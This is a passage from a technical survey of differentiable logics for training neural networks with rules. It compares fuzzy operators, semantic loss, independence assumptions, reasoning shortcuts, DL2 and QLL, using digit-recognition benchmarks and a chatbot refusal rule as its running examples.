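1 − a + ac

This is exactly the Reichenbach formula. The product connectives always give the exact probability when the predicates are independent and none appears more than once in the rule. For a single if-then rule, semantic loss is therefore just the negative logarithm of the Reichenbach truth value, and its gradients are:

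- on "refuses": −a / (1 − a + ac)
- on "harmful": (1 − c) / (1 − a + ac)

These are gradients of a loss, so training raises "refuses" and lowers "harmful". At a = c = 0, the gradients are 0 on "refuses" and 1 on "harmful", so training on a harmless exchange still pushes the harm estimate down as strongly as under the plain Reichenbach formula. At a = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the gradients are −1.03 and 1.21, and their ratio is the same as without the logarithm.

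The logarithm gives violations more weight. In the earlier batch of 990 harmless exchanges and 10 violations, the harmless ones together push "harmful" down about 17 times as hard after the sigmoid as the violations do, compared with 27 times under the plain Reichenbach loss. The harmless exchanges still dominate, which helps explain why He and colleagues could improve on semantic loss by giving satisfied cases less weight.

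A high probability for an if-then rule can also be misleading. If the predicates are independent, with a = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the rule has a probability of 0.58, but the probability of a refusal given a harmful request is only 0.3. The rule's probability is higher because it counts harmless requests as successes, while the conditional probability excludes them.

### What independence assumes

Most systems have the network output one probability for each of the n predicates and multiply them, rather than estimate a probability for each of the 2ⁿ possible assignments. This assumes that the predicates are independent once the input is known. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* illustrates the problem with a traffic light whose red and green lights can't both be on. If r and g are the probabilities of the two lights, the rule's probability is 1 − rg, which reaches 1 only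 when r or g is 0. If the input shows that one light is on but not which, r and g should both be 0.5. The formula then gives a probability of 0.25 to both lights being on, which is impossible, and training pushes the network to rule out one light without evidence.

The paper proves that something similar happens with every rule. If the predicates are treated as independent, a rule has probability 1 only when the network assigns probability 0 or 1 to enough of them to guarantee the rule, whatever the others are. For the chatbot rule, it must assign probability 1 either to the request being harmless or to the reply refusing. Suppose a request has an even chance of being harmful and the reply refuses exactly when it is. The rule can't fail, but treating the two as independent gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 probability that the request is harmful and the reply doesn't refuse, so the rule's computed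 probability is only 0.75.

The other fuzzy families correspond to different assumptions about dependence. If only a and c are known, the probability of "if a then c" can be anything from max(1 − a, c), the Kleene-Dienes value, to min(1, 1 − a + c), the Łukasiewicz value. At a = c = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1, and the example of the perfectly matched refusal reaches 1.

Modelling the dependence would still not settle which way to repair a violation. At a = 0.6 and c = 0.3, a harmful request without a refusal has probability 0.42 if the two are independent. Ruling out that case and scaling up the other three so that they sum to 1 lowers the probability of "harmful" from 0.6 to 0.31.

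Assuming independence can also separate the solutions. For "exactly one of A and B", the only solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a network moving in a straight line from one to the other passes through (0.5, 0.5), where the rule's probability falls to 0.5. If the network can instead assign any probability to each combination of truth values, the loss is convex in those probabilities.

Overconfidence can be useful. In *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) add a term that makes the network concentrate on one of the permitted answers, because they expect examples of the same class to form clusters. This suits handwritten digits, where each image has one correct answer and the data are usually enough to identify it. When the data leave several answers open, the same term makes the network confident in an answer that is only a guess.

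### Is independence to blame?

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) dispute this account in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They represented the traffic light with two handwritten digits, using 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Their training data included pairs marked as breaking the rule, and for those pairs the loss rewarded a low probability that the rule held. The independent networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly with this data, but when trained without the rule-breaking pairs, they classified both lights as off whatever the images showed. Faronius and Dos Martires conclude that the lack of rule-breaking pairs causes the bias.

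They also say that the original semantic loss includes such examples, but the definition by Xu and colleagues has no term for them. More importantly, if a rule always holds, the training data contain no violations to learn from. For example, if real traffic lights never show red and green together, the training pictures won't either. Negative examples help a network learn to judge whether an input satisfies a rule, which is a different task from making its outputs obey one.

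van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the negative examples make the traffic-light task too easy. A rule-breaking pair must contain two 1s, so it shows the network what a 1 looks like. They used a task in which the network sees two images of 0s and 1s and learns only whether the digits differ. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gives the same answers. All 20 independent networks learned to answer correctly, but 11 of them had swapped the digits.

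When the digits differ, a network that represents this ambiguity would split its probability equally between "0 then 1" and "1 then 0". A network that predicts each digit independently can't do this, because giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1 puts half the total probability on pairs of equal digits.

A network that predicted the four combinations jointly, without assuming independence, was still badly overconfident under semantic loss. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 45%, but fell to 7% with a loss that spreads probability evenly over the permitted combinations. On the traffic-light task, the joint network classified 69% to 76% of the digits correctly, depending on the loss, while the independent network with semantic loss classified 99.9% correctly. Faronius and Dos Martires had also found that a joint network favoured one permitted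 combination regardless of the images.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) treat independence as a modelling choice, so the negative results apply only to systems that impose it. DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, can represent dependent predicates by giving them shared causes. But van Krieken and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually supply a fixed program without these shared causes, so most experiments still assume independence.

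### When the predicates mean something else

The swapped digits are an example of a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a network satisfies the rule even though its predicates don't mean what the developer intended. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues formalised the idea in 2023. In the version that van Krieken and colleagues use, a shortcut replaces the predicates' true values with others in a consistent way, and the rule's answer stays the same for every case in the data.

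Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. It may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both require it to stop. The confusion does no harm until someone reuses the learned predicates in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

A reasoning shortcut, unlike vacuous satisfaction, can occur when the antecedent and consequent are both true. For example, a chatbot's "harmful" predicate might come to mean "mentions a chemical", and the chatbot might refuse all such requests. Counting how often the antecedent is true would reveal vacuous satisfaction but not this shortcut. To detect the shortcut, the developer needs some requests with independent labels for harm. The two faults can occur together, as in the rotated-six experiment.

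No connective can penalise a reasoning shortcut once the network has fully learned it. The predicates are then exactly true or false and satisfy the rule, so every fuzzy family gives the rule a truth value of 1, and semantic loss is 0. The connective can still affect which solution training reaches from a given starting point. Takemura and Inoue's comparison of the fuzzy families doesn't test this effect, because it used only ordinary digit addition, where the data identify every digit.

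Their experiments do show the effect of adding rules. In a task called MNIST-Half, a network learns digits from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The last two also work if it reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. The table gives the percentage of digits that each method read correctly:

| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
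|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Both shortcuts read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, which gives a score of about 41%. Calling every image a 0 gives about 19%. The two lowest results therefore look more like a failure to learn than a reasoning shortcut. Extra rules can remove the ambiguity, but a method must still be able to learn from them.

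When no further rules or labels are available, a network's predictions can at least reflect its uncertainty. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that starts with every predicate hidden and reveals them over several steps. Predictions within a step are independent of each other but depend on what earlier steps revealed. If the first digit is revealed as a 0, the system can adjust its prediction for the second.

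On their version of MNIST-Half, networks trained with semantic loss read 43% of the digits correctly and had a calibration error of 71%. One variant of the diffusion system read 71% correctly, with a calibration error of 5%. On a harder, more ambiguous task, the same variant read only 20% correctly, but its calibration error was 3%, compared with 82% for semantic loss. The diffusion variant's confidence was a much better guide to which digits needed checking, even though most of its readings were wrong.

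### The cost of an exact answer

Adding up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments is called weighted model counting. With 30 predicates, there are more than a billion possible assignments. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, and no known method solves it efficiently in general.

Many rules have enough structure to avoid the full sum. Ahmed and colleagues explain how a program can compile a rule into a circuit in which the parts of every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" share no predicates. Each "or" then becomes addition and each "and" becomes multiplication. For example, "if A and B, then C" can be split into "not A", "A and not B", and "A, B and C":

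(1 − a) + a(1 − b) + abc

With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3, this gives 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.216 = 0.496. The program compiles the rule into a circuit once and can reuse it for every example. Computing the probability and its gradients takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. For "exactly one of n", this reduces the work from about n² steps to about n. In the worst case, though, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the rule.

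The product connectives can approximate the exact probability with little computation. Their formulas apply directly to the rule as written, without compilation, so computing time grows only with the rule's length. The result is exact when the predicates are independent and none repeats. Otherwise, the error depends on how the rule is worded. For "exactly one of three", the two wordings gave 0.53 and 0.43 instead of the exact 0.488.

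Other approximations keep the probabilistic meaning of the rule. Some methods sample assignments instead of listing them all, and others train a second network to predict the result of the count. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* compares exact and approximate systems on learning to add two 15-digit numbers written as images. Two exact systems got 77% and 79% of the sums right, and a third ran out of time. Three approximate systems got between 73% and 77%.

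Marra and colleagues also describe algorithms that calculate guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability and narrow the gap between them for as long as the developer lets them run. A rough estimate may be enough for a training step, but a system that checks outputs while a model is running may need the guaranteed bounds.

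## Which operators have trained the most accurate models?

Networks trained with product-family operators have been the most accurate in most direct comparisons. Their lead is often only a point or two, and other choices, such as the formula for "for all" or the weight on the rule, can change accuracy by more. The two most detailed studies date from 2020 and 2021 and used small networks, so they are better evidence of how the operators behave than of how accurate a current system would be.

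### One family throughout

In the digit task of van Krieken and colleagues, where 1% of the images had labels, a network trained without rules reached 95.2%. Their main comparison used one family for every connective. They ran it with the rules about whether two images show the same digit, and again with rules about whether two digits add up to 9. The second set includes the rule that every image has some partner in the batch that brings the sum to 9. The table shows accuracy on digits, with S-implications throughout:

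| | "Same digit" rules | "Adds up to 9" rules | "Same digit" rules, shared "for all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Product | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% | 96.9% |

In the first two columns, only the product family clearly beat training without rules. The margin of error on the 95.2% was about 0.2 points, so the Gödel rules made no measurable difference. With the "adds up to 9" rules, the Łukasiewicz gradient was zero throughout training, so the network learned only from its labels.

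In the last column, all three families use the logarithm of the product for "for all", and the gap between product and Łukasiewicz shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.1. Van Krieken and colleagues also tried the adjustable mean with p = 2. Their text and column headings are inconsistent about which results belong to which "for all", but the three families are within 0.8 points of each other in both sets. Most of the product's lead therefore seems to come from its "for all". These runs also used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which may account for part of the change.

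Rules can also make a model much less accurate. On the "same digit" rules, the Yager family with p = 2 lowered accuracy to 77.7%, even though it lies between Łukasiewicz and Gödel, neither of which changed accuracy by more than 0.3 points. At p = 1.5 the Yager gradient was always zero, and at p = 20 accuracy was 95.6%.

The families also differ in their *correctly updated ratios*, which measure how much of the gradient on consequents went to raising true ones and how much of the gradient on antecedents went to lowering false ones. The product family scored 72% on consequents and 99% on antecedents, and Gödel scored 31% and 83%.

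The ratios of correct gradients reported for Łukasiewicz are unreliable. The study's table gives 86% for consequents and 12% for antecedents, but its text gives 1% for consequents. Van Krieken's thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), repeats both versions. The 1% can't belong with the 12%. A violated Łukasiewicz rule has equally large gradients for its consequent and antecedent, and these rules are true of all digits, so in every case either the consequent is true or the antecedent is false. At least one of the two gradients is therefore correct, so the two ratios must add up to at least 100%. The table's figures add up to 98%, which is close, while 1% and 12% add up to 13%. Both works report the same accuracy, 94.9%.

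A high proportion of correct gradient doesn't guarantee an accurate network either. When van Krieken and colleagues combined the Łukasiewicz "for all" with a different set of operators, 94% of the gradient on consequents and 99% of the gradient on antecedents was correct, but accuracy was only 78.2%.

### Changing one operator at a time

That result comes from a second series of experiments, which varied one part of a mixed set of operators and kept the rest fixed. The set used the logarithm of the product for "for all", the adjustable mean for "there exists", the Yager operators with p = 1.5 for "and" and "or", and the sigmoidal Reichenbach implication.

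On the "same digit" rules, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 86.6% when the minimum replaced the logarithm of the product as "for all", and to 78.2% when Łukasiewicz replaced it. The minimum and Łukasiewicz did much less harm in the one-family runs, but the rules had a weight of 1 there and 10 here, so the weight may explain much of the drop.

Varying "and" and "or" together on the "adds up to 9" rules reversed the usual order:

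| "And" and "or" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% |
| Yager, p = 1.5 | 97.0% |
| Nilpotent minimum | 96.9% |
| Yager, p = 2 | 96.8% |
| Yager, p = 20 | 94.9% |
| Gödel | 20.4% |
| Product | 20.3% |

The nilpotent minimum is min(a, b) when a + b is above 1, and 0 otherwise. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the best operators here are flat over much of their range. A flat region is less of a problem in an "and" with only two inputs than in a "for all" over a whole batch.

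That doesn't explain why the product collapsed. The same product "and" and "or" had reached 96.1% on the same rules when the other operators also came from the product family. Only the "there exists" and the implication changed, and the "there exists" is the likelier cause. The explanation that follows is an inference that the study did not test.

The product's "there exists" is nearly satisfied once an image has one partner that makes 9, whereas the adjustable mean is fully satisfied only if every partner does. Training with the adjustable mean therefore keeps raising the truth value of "these two add up to 9" for pairs where it is false. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 4, and the network gives 0.98 to "the first is a 3" and 0.01 to "the second is a 6". Since a 3 and a 6 is one way to make 9, raising "these two add up to 9" can raise "the second is a 6". The gradient on "the second is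 a 6" is 0.98 under the product "and" and 1 under the Gödel "and", so both can train the network to misread the 4 as a 6. Under the Łukasiewicz and nilpotent minimum "and", the gradient is zero because the two values add up to less than 1.

A network would also get about 20% accuracy if it recognised only two of the ten digits, such as 4 and 5, which add up to 9. The explanation fits the Yager operators at p = 1.5 and 2 less well, because they are flat over a smaller region and still did well. In any case, the 20.3% accuracy came from a combination of operators, so it can't be attributed to the product "and" alone.

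With plain gradient descent, the fixed mix reached 97.7% accuracy with the "adds up to 9" rules and 98.0% with both sets of rules, the best result in the study. Changing the rules mattered about as much as changing the connectives. With one set of operators, accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 97.1% depending on which "same digit" rules were included.

### When the labels go through the connectives too

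Van Krieken and colleagues always trained on the labelled images with cross-entropy and added the rules as a separate term. Medina Grespan and colleagues instead treated each label as a statement ("this image is a 7") and joined all the labels and rules into one long "and", so changing the operator family also changed how the network learned from its labels.

In their first task, one network classified images of handwritten digits, and two others took a pair of these images and predicted the last digit of the sum and of the product. Only the digit classifier had labelled training data. The other two learned from rules such as "if the first image is a 3 and the second is a 9, the sum ends in 2", applied to 5,000 unlabelled pairs.

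| | Digits, 1,000 labels | Sums and products, 1,000 labels | Digits, 25,000 labels | Sums and products, 25,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, S-implication | 95.0% | 87.3% | 97.7% | 91.5% |
| Product, S-implication | 95.1% | 76.9% | 99.0% | 90.1% |
| Product, R-implication | 96.3% | 88.0% | 99.2% | 91.8% |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.8% | 75.9% | 99.1% | 82.3% |

The product R-implication leads in every column, and Łukasiewicz is weakest on sums and products. But the Gödel and Łukasiewicz rows don't show results for those losses as defined, because neither would train properly in that form.

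The Łukasiewicz networks trained on a plain sum instead of the "and", and the Gödel networks needed more changes. The researchers took the minimum over each small batch instead of the whole dataset, and started training with the product R-implication for one or two passes through the data. Even then, the digit reader got worse after a few passes, because training satisfied the rules by lowering every digit estimate in the antecedents. The researchers stopped this by freezing the digit reader after the product warm-up. The digit accuracy in the Gödel row therefore comes from a network that learned its digits with product operators.

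The averages are also biased in favour of the unstable losses, because when results varied a lot between runs, Medina Grespan and colleagues ran extra trials and averaged the best three.

The ranking changed with the amount of data. With 1,000 labelled digits and 1,000 unlabelled pairs instead of 5,000, Gödel scored 62.7% on sums and products, and the product R-implication scored 53.3%. With 25,000 labelled digits, the product R-implication was ahead again, at 66.5% to Gödel's 64.1%.

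A method that kept the rules out of the loss did slightly better than any of these. It trained the digit reader first, used its readings to calculate an answer for each unlabelled pair, and trained the other two networks on those answers. With 5,000 labels and product operators, it scored 92.2% on sums and products, while joint training with the product R-implication scored 90.8%. Medina Grespan and colleagues note that this works only because the digits fully determine the answer.

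The second task was to divide sentences into phrases, with rules about which tags can follow each other. For example, a word that begins a noun phrase can't come just before a word that continues a verb phrase. Models were scored by F1, which penalises both missed phrases and wrongly marked ones. With a tenth of the training data and no rules, the product family scored 79.5, Łukasiewicz 76.5 and Gödel 70.3. Adding the rules raised each score by only 0.3 to 0.7 points, so almost all of the nine-point gap between product and Gödel comes from how each family learns from labels. The product family's loss on labels is ordinary cross-entropy, so a developer who keeps cross-entropy for the labels is unlikely to see a gap that large.

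### The dispute over the product R-implication

The product R-implication (Goguen) produced the most accurate models in Medina Grespan and colleagues' tests. But in van Krieken and colleagues' tests, models trained with it were less accurate than models trained without rules, even when all the other operators were product operators too. Accuracy in that case was 94.8%.

One explanation is that the first study needed to train consequents, while most correct repairs in the second lowered an antecedent. Neither study tests this inference directly, but the gradients and results allow a partial check.

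When a rule is violated, the logarithmic loss for the Goguen implication is −log(c/a), or log a − log c, so the gradient has size 1/c on the consequent c and 1/a on the antecedent a. Suppose the digit reader assigns fairly high probabilities to both digits, which gives an antecedent of 0.81, and the untrained sum network assigns the right answer a probability of 0.1. The Goguen gradient then has size 10 on the consequent and 1.2 on the antecedent, while the Reichenbach gradient, with the same logarithm, has sizes 3.0 and 3.3. Goguen is therefore much better at using the digit reader's predictions to train the sum network.

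Goguen has the same fault as the Gödel R-implication in irrelevant cases. When the antecedent is 0.05 and the consequent is 0.01, Goguen pushes the consequent up with a strength of 100, while Reichenbach pushes it up with a strength of only 0.05. A sigmoid or softmax reduces the 100 to about 1, which is still a strong push in the wrong direction. In the one-family runs of van Krieken and colleagues, only 4% of Goguen's push on consequents went to true statements, compared with 10% for guessing.

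Medina Grespan and colleagues' results fit the first half of the explanation. With 1,000 labels, the R-implication was more accurate than the S-implication by 11.1 points on sums and products, which appear only as consequents, and by 1.2 points on digits. With 25,000 labels, the lead on sums and products fell to 1.7 points, possibly because the additional labels stopped the S-implication from repairing violations by lowering the digit estimates.

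The second half of the explanation is wrong as stated, because most antecedents are also false in Medina Grespan and colleagues' task. Any pair of images has 100 possible combinations of digits, and 99 of them are false. A better distinction is that their sum and product networks had no labels and could learn only when training raised their outputs as consequents, whereas every predicate in the other study had some labels.

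On the phrase task, the R-implication still led the S-implication by 0.4 to 0.6 points even though all the tags had labels, so missing labels can't explain the lead there. The rules for this task have negative consequents, such as "the next word does not continue a verb phrase". These are true of most words, so raising their truth values is usually right.

Tuning could also explain part of the conflict. Medina Grespan and colleagues used validation data to choose the rule weight, learning rate, batch size and optimiser. Van Krieken and colleagues used a weight of 10 for both product implications in their one-family runs, but a smaller weight may have been necessary for Goguen because of its large gradients.

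### Accuracy and obedience

A network can satisfy a rule more often while getting worse at its main task. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, therefore measured both how often the network's predictions were right and how often its outputs satisfied the rule. They trained image classifiers on reduced datasets in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The rules described which classes resemble each other, such as that an image that might be a car should look more like a truck than a dog. They paired every "if-then" operator with the product "and", so only the "if-then" changed.

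| | Clothing: correct | Clothing: rule satisfied | Weight | Photographs: correct | Photographs: rule satisfied | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 77.6% | 84.3% | | 79.1% | 48.7% | |
| Kleene-Dienes | 75.4% | 80.6% | 0.8 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 0.6 |
| Reichenbach | 76.8% | 92.6% | 0.8 | 79.1% | 80.5% | 0.8 |
| Reichenbach, squared inputs | 76.9% | 95.9% | 1 | 78.3% | 90.7% | 1.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6% | 97.3% | 4 | 76.1% | 87.8% | 6 |
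| Goguen | 67.3% | 95.5% | 3 | 74.8% | 88.7% | 10 |
| Gödel R-implication | 63.5% | 91.3% | 3 | 77.7% | 81.6% | 1.2 |

The clothing images come from Fashion-MNIST and the photographs from CIFAR-10. The operator in the fourth row applies Reichenbach to a² and c² and takes the square root of the result. It gave the best balance, with high rule satisfaction and little loss of accuracy. With Kleene-Dienes, the clothing network satisfied the rule less often than when it was trained without it.

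Flinkow and colleagues conclude that Goguen and the Gödel R-implication do badly on both accuracy and rule satisfaction. Their figures support this only for accuracy, since models trained with Goguen satisfied the rule more often than those trained with plain Reichenbach on both datasets.

Some of the difference between the operators may come from their weights. Flinkow and colleagues tried a range of weights for each operator and kept the one with the best combined result. On the clothing images, the three operators with a weight of 3 or more lost at least 10 points of accuracy, while those with a weight of 1 or less lost no more than about 3. The researchers warn that a poor weight can make an operator such as the Gödel R-implication outperform ones that should do better. They found no quick way to choose a good weight, because results rose and fell irregularly as the weight changed and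 short trial runs did not predict long ones. In Medina Grespan and colleagues' phrase task, the best weight was about 0.0001 for Łukasiewicz and above 1 for the product R-implication.

Flinkow and colleagues also compared versions of "and" on German traffic signs. Their rule required the probabilities of related signs, such as all speed limits, to add up to nearly 0 or nearly 1. When trained without the rule, the network was right 89.9% of the time and satisfied the rule 50.0% of the time.

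| "And" | Correct | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 88.4% | 74.2% |
| Yager | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| Product | 86.5% | 77.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 85.3% | 78.4% |

In this table, ranking the operators by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by how well the models satisfy the rule. A developer would choose Gödel to get the most accurate model and Łukasiewicz to get the one that best satisfies the rule.

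*Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning*, by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, reports a later version of the experiment in which the order changed. The training program searched near each image for an altered version that broke the rule, and trained on that. The Gödel network satisfied the rule 99.4% of the time, followed by Yager at 90.1%, product at 79.8% and Łukasiewicz at 74.5%. One possible reason is that an image passes only if every group of signs does, and the Gödel operator takes the minimum, so training concentrates on the worst group. Training with the rule reduced accuracy from 56.7% to between 28.0% and 34.8%, depending on the operator. The researchers conclude that operators with good theoretical properties, such as shadow-lifting, are not always the best in practice.

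Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) found in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* that training with any of the logics they compared generally makes a network satisfy the rule much more often.

### Adding digits, from 2018 to 2026

The product has also done well where the connectives carry out the reasoning instead of only scoring the network's outputs. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2018), Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette described a system that finds logical rules from examples and uses a fuzzy "and" to work out what each candidate rule implies. The product beat the other two versions of "and" on a set of 20 symbolic problems.

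More recent tests mostly use addition, in which a network sees images of digits and learns only from their sum. In a 2026 comparison, Takemura and Inoue got 91.7% accuracy with the product and 82.9% with Gödel, with Łukasiewicz in between. They attribute Gödel's result to its sparse gradients. The product tends to produce tiny gradients, but this did little harm because each rule joined only a few conditions.

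They also computed the product as the exponential of a sum of logarithms, which is mathematically the same function, and this version scored 90.5%. The two versions differ by 1.2 points, which suggests that gaps of that size between different formulas may mean little. Gödel's deficit of almost nine points is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes a system that can run the same rules with fuzzy or probabilistic operators. The product was generally the best of the fuzzy options, but it had trouble with longer additions that involve carrying digits. It failed to find the best solution in 2 of 10 runs for both 4-digit and 10-digit numbers. This happened because the product "or" treats different ways of reaching a sum as independent, although only one of them can be true. If "3 and 4" and "4 and 3" each have a probability of 0.5, the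 sum is certainly 7, but the product "or" gives 0.75.

The Łukasiewicz "or" gives the correct value, 1, because it adds the two. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision*, used this "or" in an earlier version of their matrix method. On single-digit addition, it reached 97.7% accuracy after 31 seconds of training, while DeepProbLog reached 97.8% after 471 seconds. The method combines the Łukasiewicz "or" with a product "and", since it multiplies the values of the two digits before it applies any rule. For options that exclude each other, this combination gives the exact probability of the sum.

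## Does a low constraint loss mean that the rule holds?

The rule-satisfaction figures in the last section mostly come from checking a network's outputs on a set of test images. A network can obey a rule on all of those images and still break it after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers therefore also test a region around each image, usually all the images in which no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, has changed by more than some amount ε.

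A low loss on the data is the weakest evidence that the rule holds, because it covers only the inputs in the dataset. An adversarial search looks within the region for an altered image that breaks the rule. If it finds none, the rule may hold throughout the region, or the search may have missed a violation. A formal verifier can either prove that the region contains no violation or find one, but it may run out of time first. Verified satisfaction is the share of test images for which the verifier finds a proof.

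Testing random changes can miss errors that a directed search finds. In a study from May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained digit classifiers without any rule, then changed the pixels of test images by up to 0.2. The networks still classified 94.0% of the randomly changed images correctly, but a directed search found a change to every test image that produced a wrong answer.

### Training against the worst nearby input

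Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, made the search part of training. For each image in a batch, the program computes how the loss responds to each pixel and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that brings a violation closer. It then moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. After repeating this a number of times, it computes the rule's loss on the altered image and adjusts the network to reduce it. The whole objective is:

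minimise the average over images of [ L_data + w · (largest rule loss within the region) ]

The search only approximates the largest loss, because it can miss the worst point. Fischer and colleagues report that the search also made each pass through the data take roughly ten times as long.

The region can have a different range for each input, which suits controllers whose inputs are different physical quantities. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) defines the region this way and applies the method to a drone.

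### Two logics designed for losses

In both DL2 and Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the logic that Flinkow and colleagues propose, a lower value means a truer statement. In this table, A and B are the losses of two statements, y is a network output and t is a threshold.

| | DL2 | QLL |
|---|---|---|
| Values that count as true | 0 | 0 and below |
| "y is at least t" | max(t − y, 0) | t − y |
| "A and B" | A + B | (1/p) · log(e^(pA) + e^(pB)) |
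| "A or B" | A · B | −(1/p) · log(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB)) |
| Gradient on A in "A and B" | 1 | e^(pA) / (e^(pA) + e^(pB)) |
| Gradient on A in "A or B" | B | e^(pB) / (e^(pA) + e^(pB)) |

DL2's "and" gives the loss of every violated part the same gradient, while its "or" gives a larger gradient to the part that is closer to being satisfied. For example, if A has a loss of 2 and B has a loss of 3, the gradients for "A or B" are 3 on A and 2 on B. DL2 has no formula for "not", so it moves negations inward until they reach a comparison, and "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x".

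The QLL formulas, known as log-sum-exp, are smooth versions of the maximum (for "and") and the minimum (for "or"), and each gets closer to its exact version as p grows. The gradients for the two parts always add to 1. The more violated part gets the larger share in an "and", and the less violated part gets it in an "or".

QLL's "if a then c" is the loss of c minus the loss of a. Its gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere, like those of a Łukasiewicz implication without the flat region. It therefore pushes a towards false as hard as it pushes c towards true, even after the rule holds. The image experiments below avoid this problem because the "if" part of each rule is the image's label, which training can't change.

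DL2 and QLL differ mainly once a rule is satisfied. Suppose a network scores an image of a 3 as 5 for "3", 4 for "8", 2 for "5" and much less for the other digits. The rule is that the correct digit must have the highest score. In DL2, every comparison has a loss of 0 and no gradient. In QLL, the comparisons with "8" and "5" have losses of −1 and −3. With p = 1, their conjunction is −0.87, and its gradients with respect to the two losses are 0.88 and 0.12. A search can follow these gradients towards an altered image that looks more like an 8.

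Fuzzy operators can have the same fault as DL2. The R-implications are flat at 1 wherever c is at least a. In their 2023 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues scored "x is at most y" as 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y| + 0.05), which is also flat at 1 wherever the comparison holds. A search that starts in such a region has no gradient to follow, so it returns roughly the image it started with. The rule's loss on that image is zero, so training changes nothing.

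Fischer and colleagues' search avoids this problem by minimising the loss of the negated rule. For "y is at least t", that loss is about max(y − t, 0), which has a gradient where the rule holds. The objective that Flinkow and colleagues give for their 2026 experiments maximises the loss of the rule itself, so DL2's flat region affects it. This may explain part of DL2's weak results there, although they did not test it. Negating the rule with standard fuzzy negation would not remove the flat region, because 1 − x is flat wherever x is.

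### What a low value guarantees

DL2's guarantee applies only to a loss of exactly 0. QLL has a matching theorem that the rule holds exactly when its value is 0 or below, but the theorem applies only in the limit where "and" and "or" become the true maximum and minimum.

With a finite p, the QLL "and" can be too strict but never too lenient. Log-sum-exp is never lower than the largest loss, so if the result is below 0, every part holds. The "or" can be too lenient. If two statements both have a loss of 0.1, both are false, but with p = 5 their "or" is about −0.04, which counts as true. A developer can avoid this by training with the smooth formulas and checking the finished network with the maximum and minimum.

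Averaging the loss over images can also hide violations. A QLL loss has no lower limit, so a large margin on one image can offset a violation on another. For example, losses of −3 and 1 average to −1, even though the second image violates the rule. DL2 losses can't be negative, so an average of exactly 0 would mean that the rule held on every image in the average.

None of these guarantees covers a whole region. The theorem by Capucci and colleagues about what a QLL loss means applies to one input at a time, and they leave "for all" over a continuous region to future work. The search supplies the inputs, so the theorem does not apply to points the search misses.

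### High resistance to attack and no proofs

Flinkow and colleagues compared the logics on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 340 of their own photographs of dice. They trained each network with five random seeds. At every step, the program set the weight w so that the rule's gradient was half the size of the labels' gradient. This replaced the hand-tuned weights that made their 2023 results hard to interpret. They then gave Marabou, an automated verifier for neural networks, 30 seconds to check each image in a random subset of the test set.

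The most revealing rule was *classification robustness*, which requires the correct class to keep the highest score throughout the region. The table shows the results on MNIST, as percentages, for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. One attack on each network used the network's own training loss, and another used the QLL loss.

| Logic | Accuracy | Withstood own-loss attack | Withstood QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
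|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 97.6 | | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
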